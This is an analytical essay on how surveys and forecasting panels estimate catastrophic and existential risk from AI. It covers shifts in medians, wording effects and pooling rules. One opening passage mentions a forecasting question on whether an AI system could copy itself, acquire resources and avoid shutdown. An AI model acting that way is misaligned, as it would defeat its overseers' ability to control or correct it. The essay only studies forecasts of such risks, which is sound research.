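One of the best questions was whether an independent evaluator would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. For the pair of opponents the researchers treated as typical, the answer should on average reduce their disagreement from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, or by about 5%. Most of the disagreement between the groups concerned the longer term, or general views about how quickly the world changes.

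For at least half the participants in each group, some question would be at least 5 to 10% as informative as learning whether AI caused a catastrophe. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate this with a concerned participant who puts the risk at 25%. An event with a 20% chance of happening would lower the estimate to 6.2% if it happened and raise it to 29.7% if it didn't, so the expected estimate remains 25%. The expected movement is about 0.009, or roughly 5% of the lifetime budget of 0.1875.

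If people expected to learn so little from one of the best indicators over seven years, large swings in estimates within a few months deserve some suspicion. Several indicators together could justify larger changes, though, and the most important news may be something nobody thought to ask about.

Both groups also thought it would be highly informative to see whether their own peers changed their minds by 2030. The researchers think this is probably because a trusted colleague's change of mind would suggest that surprising evidence had appeared. Members of a panel may therefore revise their estimates together, some in response to events and others in response to their colleagues. If thirty people revise upward but twenty of them are following the other ten, their revisions are weaker evidence than thirty independent ones would be.

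### A panel on AI's impact, asked again after nine months

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel is much larger. It regularly surveys AI scientists, people in industry, policy researchers, economists, superforecasters and members of the public. In its first survey, in the summer of 2025, the panel predicted how important AI would be in 2040. It answered the question again between 20 April and 11 May 2026.

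This question was about the size of AI's impact, whether good or bad, rather than extinction. On its scale, a level 7 technology is the most important of its decade, such as credit cards, and a level 8 technology is the most important of its century, such as electricity. Agriculture is at level 9 and the rise of humans is at level 10. Panel members spread their probability over the levels, and the researchers calculated each person's average. Someone who expects AI to cure most diseases and someone who expects it to cause a disaster could both put most of their probability on level 9.

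In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute compares the answers that 264 experts and superforecasters gave in two surveys. The experts' average rose by 0.20 of a level, from 7.86 to 8.06, and the superforecasters' rose by 0.39, from 7.50 to 7.89. The public's average rose by only 0.07.

Over nine months, about 74% of the participants stayed within one level of their first answer, while 15% rose by more than that and 11% fell by more. One level is a generous tolerance, since it is the difference between credit cards and electricity, yet a quarter of the panel exceeded it. If the changes followed a bell curve with these shares at the ends, their standard deviation would be about 0.9 of a level, several times the experts' average shift.

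Given this pattern, panel members must have disagreed about what the news meant, answered somewhat at random, or both, because news that affected everyone equally would have raised nearly everyone's answer a little and lowered almost no one's. Telling the two explanations apart would take at least a third survey.

The average shift is easier to explain as a response to news. Individual errors largely cancel across 264 people, and with a standard deviation of 0.9 they would typically move the average by only about 0.05 of a level. Experts and superforecasters also moved in the same direction. AI was improving quickly at the time. When the second survey opened, the best AI system could complete software tasks that take a skilled person about an hour and a half, with 80% reliability. Before the survey closed, the evaluator METR published a result of just over three hours for a newer system.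 Some participants had therefore seen important evidence that was not available to those who answered in the first week.

The same caution applies here as with the concerned forecasters in 2023. There had been plenty of news, so a shift of this size is reasonable, but that doesn't show it was the right size. A panel that overreacted to impressive demonstrations would have moved in the same direction.

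### A baseline for global catastrophe

The panel's next survey, run between 19 May and 10 June 2026, did ask about global catastrophe as the main surveys define it. But it asked for the risk from AI in each of two scenarios. In one, progress by 2030 is slow and AI remains a capable assistant. In the other, progress is rapid and AI matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

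| The median expert's probability of an AI catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| If progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| If progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

*Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports that the median expert gave a 15% chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 if progress is rapid.

The apparent change in experts' estimates since the 2022 tournament depends on which scenario is used for the comparison. In that tournament, the median AI expert put the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 12%, and the median superforecaster put it at 2.1%. Both surveys used the same death toll and deadline. Experts would seem slightly less worried than in 2022 judging by the rapid scenario alone, and much less worried judging by the slow one.

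The tournament asked for an overall probability, whereas each 2026 figure assumes a particular future. To combine the two scenarios, we would need to know how likely people thought each was. If they were the only possibilities and rapid progress had a 30% chance, the overall risk would be 0.3 × 10% + 0.7 × 2%, or 4.4%. If rapid progress had a 70% chance, it would be 7.6%. These totals are approximate, because the median of a group's overall estimates need not equal the weighted average of its medians for the scenarios.

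The experts were also different people. About 42% of those in the tournament had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, where existential risk is a central concern, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The 2026 panel drew on a wider range of AI specialists, including economists and industry leaders. No mixture of the two scenarios could produce an overall risk as high as the 12% from 2022, but this difference may be due more to the choice of experts than to any change in their views.

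The new forecasts will be more useful if the same people answer again under the same two scenarios. Each scenario fixes the speed of AI progress up to 2030, so news that AI is progressing faster than expected should have much less effect on the answers. A large change would have to come from other news, such as evidence about whether advanced systems can be controlled, or from noise.

### The surveys of AI researchers

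AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, surveyed published AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. The surveys are repeated cross-sections, with new invitations each time. Grace, who led all four, writes in *FAQ* that almost all the questions have stayed identical so that the surveys can measure change. In the question most useful for tracking existential risk, respondents give the probability that "future AI advances" will cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species.

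The median answer to this question was 5% in both 2022 and 2023, and 10% in December 2024. AI Impacts did not publish the 2024 results until September 2026. The 2016 survey included a similar but vaguer question about "extremely bad" long-term outcomes such as human extinction, and the median answer was also 5%.

The mean rose by about an eighth between 2023 and 2024, while the median doubled. In 2023, the 1,321 researchers who answered the main question gave a mean estimate of 16.2%, a figure that *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) also uses for comparison. In 2024 the mean was 18.3%, according to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article by the Hungarian news site Portfolio.

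### How a small shift can double a median

Heaping, the clustering of answers on round numbers, explains most of the difference. When the middle of the group's opinion lies between 5% and 10%, the median answer is usually either 5% or 10%.

Suppose that 100 researchers answer as follows. In the second survey, three people who would have said 5% say 10% instead.

| Answer | First survey | Second survey |
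|---|---|---|
| 1% | 30 | 30 |
| 5% | 22 | 19 |
| 10% | 24 | 27 |
| 25% | 24 | 24 |
| Median | 5% | 10% |
| Mean | 9.8% | 9.95% |

The median estimate doubled from 5% in the first survey to 10% in the second because the number of people who gave 5% or less fell from 52 to 49. The mean rose by only 0.15 percentage points.

The real answers seem to have been close to this tipping point. Grace, Sandkühler and Stewart report in the journal version of the 2023 survey that between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the wording, gave at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. For the main question, the share must have been no more than about half, because the median was 5%. In 2024, the share was 51% across 1,489 answers to three versions of the question. Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* gives the 2024 median as 10% and the lower and upper quartiles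 as 1% and 25%, all numbers that people favour.

The share of researchers who put the risk at 10% or more may therefore have risen by a percentage point or two, or by as many as 13. We can't tell which from the medians alone. If exactly half of all AI researchers would say 10% or more, repeated surveys would report a median of 5% about half the time and 10% the other half, even if researchers' opinions didn't change.

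The same effect can hide a real change. The median stayed at 5% between 2022 and 2023, but the share of researchers giving 10% or more could have risen from 35% to 45% without changing the median. The earlier stability is therefore no stronger evidence that opinion was steady than the later doubling is that it changed suddenly. It would be more informative for every survey to report the share of researchers above several thresholds, such as 1%, 5%, 10% and 25%.

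The mean avoids this problem, but it depends heavily on the people who give very high answers. Chance differences between samples would typically shift the mean by about one point if individual answers have a standard deviation of about 22 percentage points, which is plausible for such a spread-out distribution, and if about half of the 2024 respondents saw the main version of the question, as in 2023. The mean rose by 2.1 points, about twice that amount, so there was probably some real increase among the kinds of people who responded, but it was modest.

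### Did the researchers change, or their opinions?

The respondents differed between surveys. In 2022 AI Impacts invited researchers who had published at two leading conferences, and 738 took part. In 2023 it expanded to six publication venues and received answers from 2,778 people (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2024). The median for the main question stayed at 5% despite this big change in the sample.

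The 2024 survey used the same six venues. AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 responses, of which 1,580 remained after it removed people it had invited by mistake. The response rate fell from 15% to 10%. That drop could account for the whole increase in the mean. Suppose that a third of the people who would have answered at the 2023 rate no longer did, and that their average estimate was 12%. The other two-thirds would then average 18.3%, the 2024 figure, even if nobody had changed their mind.

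A small influx of very worried people could also raise a survey's mean. Before a public event on AI risk at Harvard University, the audience answered a slightly adapted version of the question, and their mean was 50.5%, about three times the AI researchers' mean. If people like this audience had replaced 6% of the 2023 survey's respondents, the survey's mean would have risen by about two percentage points.

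Grace has good reasons to doubt that worried researchers dominate these surveys. The invitation doesn't mention risk, and only about 10% of respondents in 2023 said they had been particularly interested in the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. The median estimate among respondents who had given the subject little or no thought was 5%, the same as for all respondents. Researchers who had studied as undergraduates in Asia were less likely than others to respond and gave higher estimates, so their lower response rate would have pulled the result down.

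These checks support the claim that many ordinary AI researchers see a substantial risk. They are less useful for explaining a two-point change between surveys, because a bias too small to matter for the overall level could still produce a change that large. The most direct test would be to repeat the 2023 check on the 2024 answers. If the distribution had also shifted upward among people who had barely thought about the subject, an influx of very worried respondents could not explain the change.

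The surveyed population is also changing. AI Impacts takes its names from venues where the leading AI companies have published less and less, so researchers at those companies are probably underrepresented. Even a sample that perfectly represented each year's published researchers would leave out a growing share of the people building the most advanced systems.

### What news could explain the increase?

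Respondents to the same surveys also estimated when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than humans. The last column shows the dates by which they gave this a 50% chance.

| Survey | Median risk of extinction or similar | 50% chance of human-level AI by |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 5% (older question) | 2061 |
| 2022 | 5% | 2059 |
| 2023 | 5% | 2047 |
| 2024 | 10% | 2042 |

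Researchers had clearly taken in some news about AI's capabilities. But their expected date moved most between 2022 and 2023, by 12 years, while the median risk did not change, and moved by only five years between 2023 and 2024, while the median risk doubled. If faster progress made researchers more concerned, they seem to have been late to raise their risk estimates.

There are at least two innocent explanations. Concern may have risen in 2023 without showing in the median, for the reason given above, or researchers may not have thought that an earlier date made AI much more dangerous. The main question has no deadline, so bringing the same catastrophe forward from 2080 to 2060 should not change the answer. Faster progress raises the probability only if it affects whether a catastrophe happens at all, perhaps by leaving less time to solve safety problems.

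Because the question has no deadline, there is also no reason for the estimates to fall as safe years pass. This makes the series easier to interpret than forecasts for 2100. A lasting rise would need some other explanation, such as news, noise or a change in who responded.

A person who moved from 5% to 10% in the 14 months between the last two surveys would add 0.0025 of movement, about a twentieth of what someone at 5% should expect before learning the answer. One revision of that size is consistent with rational updating on news. But the surveys can't be used to tell whether anyone made it, because they did not track individuals. To find out how much of the increase came from people changing their minds, AI Impacts would need to survey some of the same researchers again and compare each person's two answers.

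## How much do the answers depend on how the question is asked?

Even a repeat survey of the same researchers would only show how steady their answers are to one wording of a question. They might give a very different number if the question were worded another way. Several research groups have tested this, and the differences they found between wordings are often at least as large as the changes between surveys.

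### Percentages and odds

The largest gap comes from a public survey that the Forecasting Research Institute attached to its 2022 tournament. The institute asked 912 college graduates to give the probability of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage. Their median answer was 5%, close to the experts' 6%.

In a follow-up survey, people from the same sample answered in odds. They first read ten examples of probabilities, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), dying from lightning (1 in 300,000) and a newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). They then estimated the chance of each risk as "1 in X" by filling in X.

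| Median estimate | As a percentage | As "1 in X", after examples | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction by 2100 | 5% | 1 in 15 million | 750,000 |
| Extinction caused by AI by 2100 | 2% | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 |

The estimate for extinction fell by 13.6 in log-odds, a drop too large for any plausible news to explain. By comparison, the median sceptic in the institute's 2023 project on AI risk moved by 0.56 over eight weeks of argument.

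*Public opinion about existential risk*, a survey of 395 people in the United States, also found a median of 5% for extinction within 100 years. But answers given as percentages can differ too. Rethink Priorities (2024) reports that the median American in one of its earlier surveys put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at about 15%, over seven times the college graduates' 2%. The most common answer in that survey was about 1%.

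The relative size of the two risks hardly changed in the odds experiment. The median for AI was 40% of the median for all causes when people answered in percentages, and 50% when they answered in odds. Two pairs of medians are weak evidence, but people may have a fairly stable idea of how AI compares with other dangers and almost no idea of how large the risks are. That could be enough to rank risks, but it would be useless for deciding how much to spend on them.

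### Did the format or the examples cause the gap?

The follow-up changed two things at once, so either could be responsible. Some evidence points to the format. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) reports that people generally find "a 5% chance" less risky than "1 in 20 people". Someone who wants to express mild concern might therefore choose a smaller probability when answering in odds. But that research concerns reactions to numbers supplied by someone else, so we can't use it to estimate how large the effect is when people produce the number themselves.

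Small probabilities are also much easier to write as odds. Adding a zero to the second number makes the risk ten times smaller, and "one in a million" is a familiar phrase. Few people would think of writing 1 in 15 million as 0.0000067%.

The examples may have mattered just as much. The median answer, 1 in 15 million, was close to one of them, the 1 in 10 million chance of a newborn becoming president. The blogger titotal, in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, attributes the gap to anchoring, in which people who are unsure give estimates close to a number they have just seen or thought of. If so, both answers could be distorted, because odds and lightning strikes bring tiny probabilities to mind, while everyday percentages are nearly always between 1 and 100.

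Readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement disagreed about whether the answer format or the examples mattered more, and one of them proposed an experiment that could settle it. One group would see the rare events as percentages, such as 0.0003% for death by lightning, and answer in percentages. Another would see ordinary examples, such as a 1 in 6 chance of rolling a five, and answer in odds. If the first group still said about 5% and the second gave tiny odds, the format would explain the difference. The opposite result would suggest that the examples did.

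### Would experts show the same gap?

The institute employee thought the tournament's experts would be less sensitive to the format than the public because most of them already had considered views. Superforecasters should be less sensitive too, because they are more used to working with probabilities. Another commenter replied that a much weaker effect could still be enormous. Suppose switching to odds divided the superforecasters' estimates by 1,000 and the experts' by 10,000. The superforecasters' 1% would become 0.001% and the experts' 6% would become 0.0006%, making the experts the less worried group.

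Grace doubts that AI researchers' answers are inflated in this way. Someone who believed the risk was 0.0001%, but felt they had to enter a whole number, would write 0% or 1%, not 5%. Many researchers also gave answers well above 5%, and it would be strange if all of them had meant a tiny number. She adds that the odds result has appeared only once, as far as she knows, and that nobody has shown the lower numbers to be more reliable.

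This is a good reply to the idea that people round up a tiny number they already have in mind. It's less convincing if they have no number in mind and have to turn a vague feeling into one. titotal describes a man who knows little about volcanoes and is asked how likely the Yellowstone supervolcano is to have a huge eruption in the next 50 years. He thinks 1% would be overconfident, so he says 5%. The scientific estimate is about 1 in 14,000. A cautious researcher could arrive at 5% for human extinction in the same way.

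Grace's best evidence is that researchers who have thought a lot about the social effects of advanced AI give estimates similar to or slightly higher than those of researchers who haven't. If 5% were a misunderstanding that people corrected on reflection, the first group's estimates should be lower. But people who follow this debate mostly see the risk expressed in percentages, and titotal suggests that one prominent thinker's early guess can become the accepted figure in a community. We would need to ask these researchers the question in odds to find out whether their estimates depend on the percentage format.

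*Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)* (Morris, 2023) describes two tests the institute has planned to study this problem, using skilled forecasters with a financial incentive to do well. The first would check whether their judgments of very small probabilities contradict one another. The second would score their answers in simulated worlds where researchers know the true probabilities.

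The institute was also testing a method in which people judge whether a risk is higher or lower than a familiar one, such as being struck by lightning. Comparing risks may be easier than inventing a number, but it could create the anchoring it is meant to avoid. I would want to see the same risk compared with several different events before trusting the result.

Evidence from ordinary forecasting suggests that skilled people can make fine distinctions between probabilities. Jeffrey Friedman, a co-author of a study of geopolitical forecasts, told the US Holocaust Memorial Museum that precise probabilities improved accuracy in almost every context, and especially for very rare events such as mass atrocities. But these events happen often enough for researchers to check the forecasts, so the finding may not extend to probabilities of one in a million.

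### Three questions about extinction

Two different answers contradict each other only if the questions describe the same event, or if one event includes the other but is given a lower probability.

AI Impacts gives each respondent one of three versions of a question at random. The main version asks for the probability that "future AI advances" will cause extinction or similar disempowerment. The second replaces that phrase with "human inability to control future advanced AI systems", and the third adds "within the next 100 years" to the main version. In 2023 the median answer was 10% for the second version and 5% for the other two.

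In the second result, extinction from losing control of AI received the higher probability. It should have the lower one, because losing control is only one of the ways AI advances could cause extinction. Nobody contradicted themselves, because each person saw only one version of the question. But the groups were random samples of the same population, so the researchers' answers were incoherent as a whole. A likely reason is that naming a specific cause makes a disaster easier to imagine.

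The clustering of answers at round numbers probably makes the problem look worse than it is. About 51% of those asked about losing control said 10% or more, and the share for the main question could have been 48%. With roughly 660 people answering one version and 1,321 the other, a three-point gap could easily be chance. But the two medians were also 5% and 10% in 2022, and even similar answers would be incoherent, because the figure for losing control should be lower.

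The 100-year version doesn't contradict the main one, even though their medians are equal. Researchers may have thought nearly all the risk fell within the next century, or they may have paid little attention to the deadline.

### When will machines do everything?

The same surveys contain a clearer contradiction about when AI will match humans. Half of the respondents estimate the probability that machines will outperform people at every task by given years. The others name the years by which that probability will reach 10%, 50% and 90%. Someone who gives 50% for 2050 in the first format should name 2050 as the 50% year in the second.

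*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports that in 2023 the 50% date was 34 years away in the first format and 17 years away in the second. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports the same kind of discrepancy in all of the 2016 survey's prediction questions. AI Impacts combines the two formats with equal weight. This keeps the surveys comparable, but the headline date depends on that choice, and nobody knows which format is more accurate.

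The surveys also ask some respondents when machines will be able to do every *occupation* better and more cheaply than people. These are the dates with a 50% chance:

| Survey | Every task | Every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

(AI Impacts first reported the 2022 date for tasks as 2059, then recalculated it.)

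Occupations are made up of tasks, so machines that could do every task should also be able to do every occupation. Both questions are about what will be feasible, not what employers will adopt. The date given for occupations should therefore be no later than the date for tasks, but it was at least 56 years later every time.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* offers several possible explanations for the different dates. Only the question about tasks told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption, so the dates could legitimately differ if respondents thought a disaster was quite likely to set science back for decades. Before the question about occupations, respondents estimated dates for automating the work of truck drivers, surgeons, shop workers and AI researchers, and named a job they thought would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about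 particular jobs may have made full automation seem more distant. Some respondents may also have answered about adoption rather than feasibility, despite the instructions. Except for the assumption about disruption, these explanations all involve an effect of wording or a misreading.

### Extinction and near-extinction on Metaculus

Some estimates that seem to contradict each other are for different outcomes. At one time, Metaculus gave a 0.3% chance of human extinction by 2100. A linked series of questions implied that the population had about a 12% chance of falling by more than 95% over the same period, based on the ordinary crowd forecast, or 4% in a version that gave more weight to members with good records.

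A 95% fall in population would still leave about 400 million people alive. The forecasts are consistent if roughly 1 in 40 such collapses would end in extinction by 2100, or 1 in 12 using the lower figure, and both ratios seem reasonable.

A third Metaculus forecast is harder to reconcile with the other two. It put the existential risk from artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most kinds of intellectual work, at between 9.3% and 50%, depending on when AGI arrives. If AGI had a 90% chance of arriving before 2100, the risk from it would be at least 8.4%. For the forecasts to agree, no more than about 1 in 28 of the existential catastrophes from AGI could be an extinction before 2100. This is possible, because an existential catastrophe can leave survivors or happen later, but I doubt that many forecasters had such a low proportion in mind.

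Incentives may explain part of the difference. Some Metaculus members have joked about giving extinction a very low probability because they won't get a score if everyone is dead. This incentive may be weaker for a 95% collapse, since survivors might still score the forecasts.

People may also picture a milder event than the one in the question. The 2022 tournament counted a fall below 5,000 people as extinction, which means 99.99994% of humanity would die. In a comment on Morris's post, Vasco Grilo guesses that many forecasters were imagining losses of 99% to 99.99%. A 99.99% loss would leave 800,000 people. Grilo recommends asking about several levels of survival between 90% of humanity and 5,000 people, which would show whether estimates fall as the event becomes more extreme.

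### A vote share reported as a probability

Researchers can also change the meaning of an answer when they report it. In its first survey in 2025, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress by 2030 and asked members what percentage of the panel would choose each one in December 2030 as the closest match to reality. The average expert's answer was 23% for rapid progress and 28% for slow.

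The Forecasting Research Institute first reported these figures as the chances of rapid and slow progress. Readers objected that a share of votes is not a probability. A forecaster who expects a candidate to win 55% of the vote may think the candidate is almost certain to win. In November 2025 the institute corrected its report to say that the average expert expected 23% of panel members to choose the rapid scenario.

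The probability someone gives a scenario could differ a lot from the share of a panel they expect to choose it. Suppose someone gives rapid progress a 5% chance. They expect 80% of the panel to choose that scenario if it happens, and 5% to choose it even if it doesn't. Their expected vote share is 0.05 × 80% + 0.95 × 5%, or 8.75%, nearly twice their probability.

The panel never gave a probability of rapid progress. Mistaking 23% for that probability matters for existential risk because readers might then use it to combine the panel's 2026 estimates of catastrophe for the two scenarios.

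### Wording compared with time

The table below sets the gaps between questions asked at about the same time beside the changes in answers to a single question.

| Estimate | Gap between questions | Change over time |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers' median risk of extinction or similar | 5% or 10% (2023) | 5% to 10% (2023 to 2024) |
| 50% date for every task, asked by year or by probability | 17 years (2023) | 13 years (2022 to 2023) |
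| 50% date for every task or every occupation | 69 years (2023) | 13 years for tasks, 48 for occupations (2022 to 2023) |
| Metaculus on extinction or a 95% collapse by 2100 | Factor of 12 to 40 | Factor of about 3 for extinction (1% in July 2019, 0.3% later) |

The Metaculus gap partly reflects a real difference between the events. In the other rows, the wording made at least as much difference as a year or so of news, even though that period included the releases of ChatGPT and GPT-4. The odds experiment found a much larger difference than any in the table, but it tested only the public and changed the examples along with the format.

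A wording effect distorts comparisons over time less if it stays constant. If one format always doubles people's estimates, a real 50% increase will still appear as a 50% increase. But the effect can change. Between 2016 and 2022, the expected date for automating every task moved one year earlier, while the date for every occupation moved 28 years later, so even the direction of the trend depended on the question. Both dates moved earlier in the next two surveys, which is better evidence of a real change of opinion than either series alone.

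## Does pooling many forecasters make estimates steadier?

Pooling means combining several people's estimates into one number. If one person answers too high by accident and another too low, their errors partly cancel in the average. How much steadier the average becomes depends mainly on whether people make their errors independently.

### What an average removes

Suppose *n* forecasters each give an estimate with a random error of variance *s*², and the errors of any two forecasters have correlation *c*. The error of the average is the sum of the individual errors divided by *n*. The variance of that sum contains *n* terms of *s*², one for each forecaster, and *n*(*n* − 1) terms of *cs*², one for each ordered pair. Dividing by *n*² gives the variance of the average's error:

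[*ns*² + *n*(*n* − 1)*cs*²] / *n*² = *s*²(*c* + (1 − *c*)/*n*).

As the group grows, (1 − *c*)/*n* shrinks towards zero, but *c* does not change. The table gives the typical error of the average, in percentage points, when each person's error has a standard deviation of 4 points.

| Number of forecasters | Independent errors | Correlation of 0.1 | Correlation of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
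| 5 | 1.8 | 2.1 | 2.7 |
| 25 | 0.8 | 1.5 | 2.3 |
| 100 | 0.4 | 1.3 | 2.2 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 1.3 | 2.2 |

With 25 forecasters, the pooled estimate has an error of 0.8 points if their errors are independent and 2.3 points if their errors have a correlation of 0.3. At that correlation, adding 75 more forecasters would lower the error only to 2.2 points, and a group of any size would be no more accurate than about three (1/0.3) independent forecasters.

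In a large panel, even a tiny correlation between members' errors can make the average much less steady. If the 264 members of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel had changed their answers about AI's impact only through independent errors, their average would typically have moved by 0.05 of a level. If those errors had a correlation of 0.05, it would typically have moved by 0.21 of a level, as much as the experts' average actually rose. News is still a good explanation for that rise, but the size of the panel doesn't rule out a shared error.

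The spread of answers in a single survey can't show how correlated the forecasters' errors are, because a shared error shifts every answer together and leaves the spread unchanged. Close agreement is therefore weak evidence of accuracy. *When AI Advisors Agree* (2026) examined a "council" of AI forecasts of asset returns. The council made larger errors when its members disagreed more, but so did a forecast of no change, largely because members disagreed more about volatile assets. The council's average error was close to that of the no-change forecast.

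### Where shared errors come from

Forecasters share news. If a hundred people watch the same impressive AI demonstration and all overreact, their average overreacts too.

Forecasters also share arguments. In the 2022 existential risk tournament, participants worked in teams and read one another's explanations, so a persuasive mistake could spread. *Is it so much to ask for a nice reliable aggregated x-risk* quotes a Metaculus commenter who thought one of their comments had arguably changed the community's estimates by about 10%.

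Everyone in a survey normally reads the same question. Recruiting ten times as many college graduates for the odds experiment would have made each median more precise, but it would not have brought the medians for percentages and odds closer together.

These shared errors make the pooled estimate less steady only if they change between surveys. A constant effect of wording doesn't affect revisions, but a shared mood that differs from one survey to the next does. If all the errors are independent from one survey to the next, the variance of the revisions they cause is twice the variance in the formula above. For the 25 forecasters with a correlation of 0.3, the average would typically move by 3.2 points between surveys without any news, compared with 1.1 points if the forecasters' errors were independent of each other and 5.7 points for one person alone.

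### Four ways to combine five forecasts

The formula applies to a simple mean, but researchers often combine forecasts in other ways. A trimmed mean discards the highest and lowest forecasts before averaging. The geometric mean of odds averages the forecasts' log-odds and converts the result back into a probability.

Suppose five people put the risk of extinction at 0.01%, 0.1%, 1%, 10% and 50%. The first row below pools those answers, and each later row changes one of them.

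| | Mean | Trimmed mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original answers | 12.2% | 3.7% | 1% | 1.0% |
| 50% becomes 20% | 6.2% | 3.7% | 1% | 0.8% |
| 0.01% becomes 0.0001% | 12.2% | 3.7% | 1% | 0.4% |
| 1% becomes 2% | 12.4% | 4.0% | 2% | 1.2% |

The mean depends mostly on the highest answers. It halves when the most worried person moves from 50% to 20%, but barely changes when the least worried person divides their estimate by 100. The geometric mean of odds is sensitive to both the highest and lowest answers, but here the lowest has the larger effect, because dividing a probability by 100 changes the log-odds much more than moving from 50% to 20% does. A single answer of zero would make this pooled estimate zero, whatever the other answers were.

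Neither of these changes affects the median or the trimmed mean, so both measures protect well against typing errors and jokes. Noise can still move them, though. The median doubles when the middle person moves from 1% to 2%, and such jumps can be larger because answers cluster on round numbers.

### The rules disagree most about extinction

The choice of pooling rule matters little in many ordinary forecasts. *Every pooling rule has its world* (Tammet, Järv and Draheim, 2026) compares pooling rules on two forecasts of 30% and 80%. The mean is 55%, and the geometric mean of odds gives 57%.

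Forecasts of extinction are so spread out that the choice can matter more than several years of news. Grilo pooled the 2022 tournament's forecasts in several ways, again as annual risks without the zeros:

| Annual risk of extinction | Mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds | Highest ÷ lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From any cause | 0.165% | 0.029% | 0.014% | 12 |
| From AI | 0.120% | 0.013% | 0.0055% | 22 |
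| From nuclear war | 0.021% | 0.0013% | 0.0009% | 22 |
| From natural causes other than disease | 0.0084% | 0.00006% | 0.00005% | 179 |

If the annual risks in the first row stayed constant for the 78 years the forecasts cover, they would add up to roughly 12%, 2.2% and 1.1%. All three come from the same people's answers. For comparison, the median risk in the surveys of AI researchers doubled between 2023 and 2024, the largest change in the series.

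A few people strongly influence these results. The highest extinction forecast, an annual risk of 4.04% (about 96% over the whole period), accounts for about a sixth of the mean of all 152 answers. Replacing the five answers of zero with the lowest positive answer would reduce the geometric mean of odds by about half. If the tournament were repeated, either figure could change noticeably because one to five people changed their minds or didn't return.

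Of the three specific causes, AI ranks first, nuclear war second and natural causes last under every rule. The ratios between their estimates are less stable. Nuclear war is about 20 times as likely as natural causes according to the medians, but only 2.5 times as likely according to the means.

### Is the disagreement noise?

The best way to combine forecasts depends on why people disagree. Suppose everyone would say 1% if they made no errors, but half of them err upward by a factor of ten and half downward. Their answers are then about 10% and 0.1%. The mean is about 5%, so averaging turns random errors into a consistent overestimate. The geometric mean of odds gives about 1%.

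Satopää and colleagues describe the same effect in geopolitical forecasting. Probabilities can't go below 0% or above 100%, so noise tends to raise low forecasts and lower high ones. As a result, a simple mean of many noisy forecasts ends up too close to 50%.

But 5% could also be the right answer. Tammet and colleagues show that averaging probabilities is correct when exactly one of several alternatives applies and we don't know which. If one person's theory implies a 10% risk of extinction, another's implies 0.1%, and we find the two equally plausible, the probability of extinction is 5.05%. The geometric mean, 1%, would understate it by a factor of five.

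The disagreement about AI in the 2022 tournament seems to come more from rival theories than from random errors, since months of discussion did little to reduce it. That favours using the mean to combine the two camps, AI experts and superforecasters. Within each camp, people hold similar theories and still differ enormously, so the case for the median or the geometric mean of odds is stronger. A researcher could pool each camp separately and then average the two results. For extinction from AI by 2100, the median was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters, so counting the camps equally would give about 1.7%.

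*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) generally reports medians, but it uses means for questions that ask people to divide 100% among several scenarios, because the means add up to 100% and the medians might not.

Murphy and colleagues also show how much a single pooled number leaves out. On questions where panel members could express uncertainty, the researchers combined everyone's answers into one distribution. Disagreement between people accounted for 51% of the variation, and each person's own uncertainty for the other 49%. For example, a quarter of the experts expected AI-discovered drugs to earn most of the sales revenue from newly approved US drugs in 2040, while another quarter expected less than 10%. These questions were about AI's progress and effects rather than extinction. But a panel's median could stay the same while its members moved much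 further apart or closer together, and a reader who saw only the median would miss the change.

### Extremizing

All the rules so far give a result between the lowest and highest forecasts. That can be too cautious when people have different evidence. *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?* (2021) gives the example of a coin whose long-run share of heads is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Two experts each see a separate toss come up heads, and each concludes that the next toss has a 2/3 chance of heads. Averaging their forecasts gives 2/3, but between them they have seen two heads, which justify 3/4.

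If both experts had watched the same toss, 2/3 would have been correct. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) explains that the less the experts' information overlaps, the further the pooled forecast should move from what they believed beforehand.

Forecasting researchers call this adjustment extremizing. They usually do it by multiplying the average log-odds by a factor γ greater than 1, which pushes the forecast away from 50%. In the coin example, γ would need to be about 1.6.

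Extremizing multiplies the log-odds by a factor γ, so it also multiplies every later revision in log-odds by γ, whether news or noise caused the revision. With γ at 1.5, a rise in the average from 50% to 60% becomes a rise from 50% to 65%. A rise from 1% to 2% becomes a rise from 0.10% to 0.29%, so the estimate almost triples instead of doubling. But in percentage points this second revision shrinks from 1 to 0.19, because extremizing moves both estimates closer to zero. Anyone who compares the volatility of an extremized series with that of an ordinary average therefore needs to say which scale they are using.

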